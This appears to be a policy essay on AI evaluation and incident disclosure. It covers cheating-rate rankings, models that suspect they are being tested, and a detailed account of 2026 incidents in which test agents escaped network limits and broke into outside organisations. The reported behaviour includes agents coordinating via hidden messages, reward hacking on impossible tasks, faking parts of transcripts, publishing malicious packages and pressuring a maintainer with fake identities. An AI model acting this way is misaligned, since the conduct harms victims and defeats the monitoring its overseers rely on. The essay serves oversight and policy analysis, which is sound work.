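| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little, since the plausible range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Large differences are useful to a regulator because they show that a low rate is achievable. The regulator can then fairly ask a developer near the bottom whether it measured the problem before release and what it did in response. If the developer hadn't measured the problem, the regulator has found neglect.

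Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. According to Faisal, it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers. It is also working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has led the board's safety committee, and OpenAI's models took the four best places in the ranking on cheating.

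None of this shows that the results are biased. Gray Swan also published a very poor result for its partner Nvidia: repeated attacks hidden in the material that Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL model was processing almost always succeeded. Readers could judge such ties better if testers disclosed how much money was involved. Transluce, another evaluator, does this in its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. In 2025 it received 32 percent of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6 percent from OpenAI employees, all as donations.

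A second tester with different funders also helps. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published the rates at which five models tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives figures from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. Anthropic's two models tried to cheat less often than OpenAI's three, the reverse of the order at the top of Gray Swan's table. The institute tested older models on different tasks, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other, but they are a good reason not to judge a company by one ranking.

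### Models that suspect a test

Even an honest and thorough test can mislead if the model behaves better when it detects signs of a test. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted. Researchers found the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen designed its software to do this, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

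In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developers intend. The institute therefore had few chances to observe the model when it wasn't considering this possibility, though the figure doesn't show that the model behaved better as a result.

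Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 5 percent of tasks when it suspects nothing and in 0.5 percent when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test cases, the measured rate is 0.96 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 5 = 0.68 percent. If it suspects a test in only 10 percent of real tasks, the true rate on those tasks is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.55 percent, almost seven times as high. If the testers counted only the cases where the model suspected nothing, they would have 40 out of every 1,000. They would expect two shortcuts among those 40, but about 13 percent of the time they would see none.

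Questioning the model doesn't solve the problem. CyberScoop reports that in the institute's July tests, models often failed to admit that they had cheated. Reading a model's reasoning helps but misses some cases, and a model may suspect a test without writing that down. Testers can build more realistic tests from real tasks and compare the results with the model's behaviour in ordinary use, which serves the same purpose as the satellite data in Zou's study. A developer's safety report should at least state how often the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested, because readers need that number to judge how far to trust a clean result.

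### What a regulator can do about neglect

A regulator that suspects neglect could test without warning. For AI, it could open ordinary customer accounts and test models on random dates. But measuring a model's most dangerous abilities requires a version without safeguards, which the developer has to supply, and asking for it reveals the test. The model may also detect that it is being tested. Zou saw practical problems even with unannounced air monitoring, because staff have to prepare the filters and a secret schedule might leak to local polluters.

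Zou found some support for measuring more often. Around sites that ran every third day, the gap between monitored and unmonitored days was below 0.3 percent and could have been due to chance. For AI, the equivalent is to test small random samples of ordinary use throughout the year, which also gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. This sampling costs more than an occasional inspection and raises the privacy problems of any search of people's conversations.

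Another response is an adverse inference, which assumes that the missing evidence would have hurt whoever failed to produce it. The EPA does this in its Acid Rain Program, which makes power plants measure their own emissions continuously. Mu and colleagues explain that if a plant captures less than 90 percent of its hourly sulphur dioxide readings, the EPA fills the gaps with the highest value from the previous 720 hours. A plant therefore gains nothing by switching off its monitor on a day of high emissions, and compliance has been nearly perfect.

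Under a similar rule for AI, if a developer skipped a model's cyberattack test, the model would be treated as over the threshold until the developer ran it. The objection is that this punishes innocent gaps as heavily as deliberate ones, and a small developer may have more innocent gaps. Mu and colleagues suggest a milder approach, estimating missing pollution readings from other monitors within 20 miles. The estimates worked well where they could be checked, but the method could fill only 39 percent of the gaps. Two AI models of similar size can differ far more than the air in neighbouring suburbs, so estimates for AI would be better grounds for an investigation than for a restriction.

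An adverse inference also encourages firms to run a bad test instead of none, as the burden on untested apps did in the symptom-checker example. The presumption should therefore apply to any developer that hasn't met a stated testing standard, even if it has run a test.

Courts could also hold firms liable for choosing not to investigate harm. Wagner (2023), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, proposes that tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, should require companies to investigate rigorously what they have chosen not to know about widespread harms, as well as to disclose what they do know. She builds on Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy", which Schachtman Law's *The Knowledge Remedy Proposal* (2020) describes as a duty on defendants to carry out the studies that people suing them need. Lin, in *Deciphering the Chemical Soup*, similarly proposes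 recognising a new type of public nuisance that courts could use to compel chemical testing.

Ordering a study is probably more effective than increasing the damages. In the app example, damages would have to more than triple before the company chose to test. A court-ordered study makes outsiders more likely to find the harm, and if that likelihood is high enough, the company tests even if damages stay the same. The company shouldn't run the study itself, though, since it could choose a weak design. The court could appoint the researchers and bill the company.

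The main objection to this kind of liability is that courts judge with hindsight. Once a harm is known, the test that would have found it looks obvious, and any company that skipped it looks as if it chose ignorance. A developer that feared this might spend heavily on remote dangers to protect itself in court and neglect more likely ones. It is also hard to prove that a company deliberately chose ignorance when lawyers advise staff not to write down their worries. And if a court requires evidence of harm before it will order a study, injured people need the kind of evidence the study is meant to produce, as EPA did under the 1976 chemicals law.

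A narrower rule would avoid much of this. A company could be liable for skipping a test if a published standard called for it or most competitors ran it, and if the test's cost was small compared with the harm it might have revealed. The symptom-checking company would be liable for refusing a $2 million study that all its rivals had bought, but not for missing a danger that nobody had thought to look for.

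## Tracing who found the AI agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, several AI developers had complete transcripts of their tests of hacking ability but didn't know what had happened in them, because nobody had read the transcripts. During the tests, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by running commands and using software) had broken into the systems of real organisations. The developers found most of these break-ins only after one victim had gone public.

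### Early warnings at OpenAI

In May, agents that OpenAI was training and testing began leaving one another messages on a server that supplied them with software. They also exploited flaws in the server to get internet access, which OpenAI had tried to block. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives several dates on which staff noticed part of this.

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic made the server unavailable, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, told its maker about the flaw and resumed testing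 on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't grasped the significance of the messages at that point. It also conceded that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. There is no sign that anybody hid anything. Staff investigated, found part of the problem and repaired the server, but the people who could have halted the tests didn't learn how much the agents were doing together. OpenAI's deadline under a reporting law would have started in July if the law counted only what senior leaders know, but could have started in late May if it counted what any employee knows.

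### How Hugging Face found the attack

The agents then attacked Hugging Face, where they expected to find material about their tests. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates their activity there from 9 to 13 July and reports that it ended after the company's security team cut off network access. Hugging Face detected the attack with its own monitoring. It informed law enforcement and told the public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It did not know at the time whose model was responsible.

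Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the safety filters blocked the material because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own computers. METR ran into similar filters when it investigated the attack for OpenAI, and OpenAI switched them off. A law could require developers to switch off their filters for any victim whose identity they can verify, since a smaller company might have no other way to analyse its own logs.

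On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a new alert led OpenAI's staff to files that its agents had stored on an outside service. On 20 July they found Hugging Face login credentials among the files and called the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, eight weeks after its staff had first seen forbidden internet access.

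OpenAI disclosed its role soon after it made the connection. But Hugging Face already had a strong clue, so OpenAI probably couldn't have kept it secret for long.

### What METR could investigate

OpenAI investigated the attack with help from the security company CrowdStrike and other experts hired to assist its outside lawyers. It also invited METR. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

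About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for another way to get a passing score. OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to find or steal the answers. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but they expected the program to check how they had done it. As METR understood it, OpenAI hadn't implemented that check. The disagreement affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better wouldn't have stopped agents that could already produce them.

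METR's agreement with OpenAI limited it to seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. It couldn't examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and an attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. METR could therefore explain what the agents did, but not why staff had let the tests continue. According to The Decoder, METR had argued that a full investigation should trace the causes back to training and might take weeks or months.

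METR depended on OpenAI for its records but found a good way to check whether they were complete. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI provided a broader one, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had sent them. From the matches, it estimated that it had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Any investigator with two sets of records of the same events can use this method to check whether one is incomplete.

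The transcripts were so long that METR had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, read most of them. METR acknowledged it couldn't rule out that the model had misled it. It also found that agents had faked small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it had seen affected the logs its graders and monitors read. The two organisations may have been describing different logs, but METR couldn't check because it had no direct access to OpenAI's systems.

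OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, though not the basic terms of the engagement. METR stated that, apart from cuts it had marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. It also wrote that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators had influenced its "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its findings and deserves credit for admitting the pressure. But investigators with a legal right to evidence, such as those who investigate American air crashes, don't depend on a company inviting them back.

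### Break-ins in Anthropic's old transcripts

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic had told its models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left them connected. The models then broke into three organisations. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour.

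Anthropic notified Irregular and the organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

In August, while Anthropic was collecting transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, it found a set that its first search had missed. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, a break-in from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other cases as serious.

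Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It later re-ran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos 5 usually continued even when the changes made it clearer that the setting was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. One of its new monitors would have made a similar mistake, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the break-in was simulated.

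METR's terms at Anthropic are better than they were at OpenAI, though they still depend on the company's consent. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the incident period, and lets employees share confidential information.

### A problem shared through one testing company

Irregular had given a fictional company in one of its tests a name that matched a real website. It had run the test for several AI developers, and models from more than one of them attacked the site. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic had known the test was connected to the internet until Anthropic searched its transcripts. Irregular then told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had broken into a real website. The day before, OpenAI had said it had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached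 Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI (2026) disclosed the new incident on 4 August.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had also broken into an outside company during one of Irregular's tests. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) dated Meta's disclosure to 5 August. However, Fortune (2026) reported that the news site The Information broke the story on 6 August and Meta then confirmed it. CTV News also put the news report before Meta's statement. If that order is right, Meta confirmed a leak instead of volunteering the information.

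Irregular wrote in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had waited to publish until all the relevant customers had commented. It said the problem had been hard to spot because the break-ins occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and because a hacking test naturally produces logs full of suspicious activity.

Irregular was considerate to wait, since its customers had their own victims to notify. But it knew better than anyone how many developers the problem affected, and it was the last to give a public account. California and New York require developers to report incidents, but not the companies that run tests for them. If a law required testing companies to report too, a regulator could learn of a shared problem from one report and alert every developer that used the test.

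### The UK institute's own incident

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered an incident while it was still happening. On 25 July it began a hacking exercise in which it ran seven models a total of 122 times. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure the most the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security staff noticed on 28 July that data was leaving through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped the tests within about an hour.

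Claude Mythos 5 had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Across 10 of the runs, AISI counted 19 actions outside the permitted scope, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no evidence that the actions had done real harm. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI was not monitoring the exercise as it ran. By then, the agents had been acting for up to three days.

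AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the alert, and published its account the next day. It had already notified GitHub, which hosted the project. It also planned a review by METR and searched its records for similar behaviour. The search covered about 40,000 past transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Anthropic responded mildly at first, calling for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). By October it described the conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*. AISI replayed the scenario and published its findings that month in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated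 person didn't make it attack less often, even though, when asked separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's early statements were more reassuring than their later ones. This is understandable when a company has had only a few days to read thousands of long transcripts, and making companies wait until they are sure would be a mistake. A reporting law should require a quick first report and a fuller one a few months later. It should also state that an honest correction isn't evidence that the company lied the first time.

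| Incident | When it happened | Who discovered it | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 9–13 July | Hugging Face, during the attack; OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Three break-ins by Claude models | From April | Anthropic, on 24 July | 30 July |
| Fourth break-in by a Claude model | January | Anthropic, in August | September |
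| OpenAI's models attack a website in Irregular's test | Not disclosed | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta's model attacks a company in Irregular's test | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 5 or 6 August |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol act outside AISI's exercise | 25–28 July | AISI, on 28 July | 4 August |

The four Anthropic break-ins, and the two during tests that Irregular ran for OpenAI and Meta, became public only after the Hugging Face attack did. AISI found its incident a week after OpenAI's announcement, but through an alert that would have gone off even without the announcement.

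### What the companies and authorities did next

OpenAI extended its automated monitoring of models' reasoning to the training and testing of its most advanced models. The most serious alerts now reach staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI said this monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it said this, and a known attack is easier to catch.

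On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It later paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The new controls evidently hadn't blocked every route to the internet. OpenAI stopped work this time, whereas in June its staff had let the test continue. In November it added the reviews and safety cases described in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

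Anthropic described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) how it hardened its test environments and set conditions that outside testers must meet before running unreleased models without the usual filters. AISI decided to stop granting internet access by default and to require its staff to justify it for each test.

Government action took longer. In mid-October the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. According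 to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The AI Act's research exemption may hinder those investigations.

### The case that disclosure worked

Within 17 days of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had searched its transcripts, Irregular had fixed its test, and the public knew about break-ins by three developers' models. No regulator had ordered any of this, and California had decided that the attack on Hugging Face fell below the threshold of its reporting law. Anthropic wrote that it began its review in response to OpenAI's disclosure.

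The sequence began with Hugging Face, a victim with unusually good monitoring and an obvious interest in warning its users. The organisations that Anthropic's models broke into were probably more typical, and at least two of them had not noticed the break-ins. If the agents had attacked only organisations like these, OpenAI might still have found the problem through its alert of 19 July, but it would have had much less reason to tell anyone.

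Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence that developers will report what they could hide. On 24 July it knew about three break-ins that neither Irregular nor the victims it later reached had detected. It told them within three days and the public within six. Anthropic had reasons to expect exposure, since its employees knew and OpenAI's announcement had prompted people to look for similar cases. But it later searched 481 million transcripts and published a harsher assessment of its own models, which a company trying to keep quiet would be very unlikely to do.

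### Whether the companies that disclosed fared worse

OpenAI and Anthropic published the most about their incidents. The FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed these two companies, and the Commission reportedly plans to investigate the same two. Anthropic said the FTC's inquiry could bring significant costs and force the company to change how it designs its models. Meta issued a much shorter statement about a break-in that came from the same faulty test, and received a critical letter from a senator. A lawyer advising another developer could reasonably conclude that it is safer to say little.

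The severity of the incidents is at least as good an explanation. OpenAI's agents carried out a coordinated attack on a major platform, and Anthropic had four break-ins and most of the misconduct in AISI's exercise. Meta confirmed one incident. California sued OpenAI over the worst attack but did not sue Anthropic, although Anthropic had been at least as open. The FTC began its inquiry during the summer and covered subjects beyond the incidents. According to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), the FTC said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

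There are too few companies to separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of having more to disclose. The best comparison would be with a developer that found an equally serious break-in and kept quiet, but outsiders can't identify such a company until somebody exposes it. Irregular didn't name its customers, so its account doesn't reveal whether Google or xAI was among them. Nobody should assume their models behaved well, given how often some of them cheated in Gray Swan's tests.

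Companies that expect to be punished for openness may keep quiet even if regulators never meant to punish it. Suppose a developer expects an investigation costing $50 million if it discloses a break-in, and a total cost of $200 million if it hides the break-in and gets caught. Hiding is cheaper on average when the chance of getting caught is below 25 percent. If the law halves the cost of disclosure, that threshold falls to 12.5 percent. A legislature could lower the cost of disclosure by reducing penalties for companies that come forward, as EPA's audit policy does, while still letting victims claim for their losses.

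It could also make who gets investigated depend less on who discloses. When OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, a regulator with the right powers could have ordered every developer of advanced models, and every company that tests them, to search their test transcripts for unauthorised internet access, explain how they had searched and report the results by a fixed date. It could then have checked a random sample of transcripts from each company, including those that reported nothing. Google, Meta and xAI would have had to answer too, so Anthropic would not have faced more questions than its competitors for having looked first.
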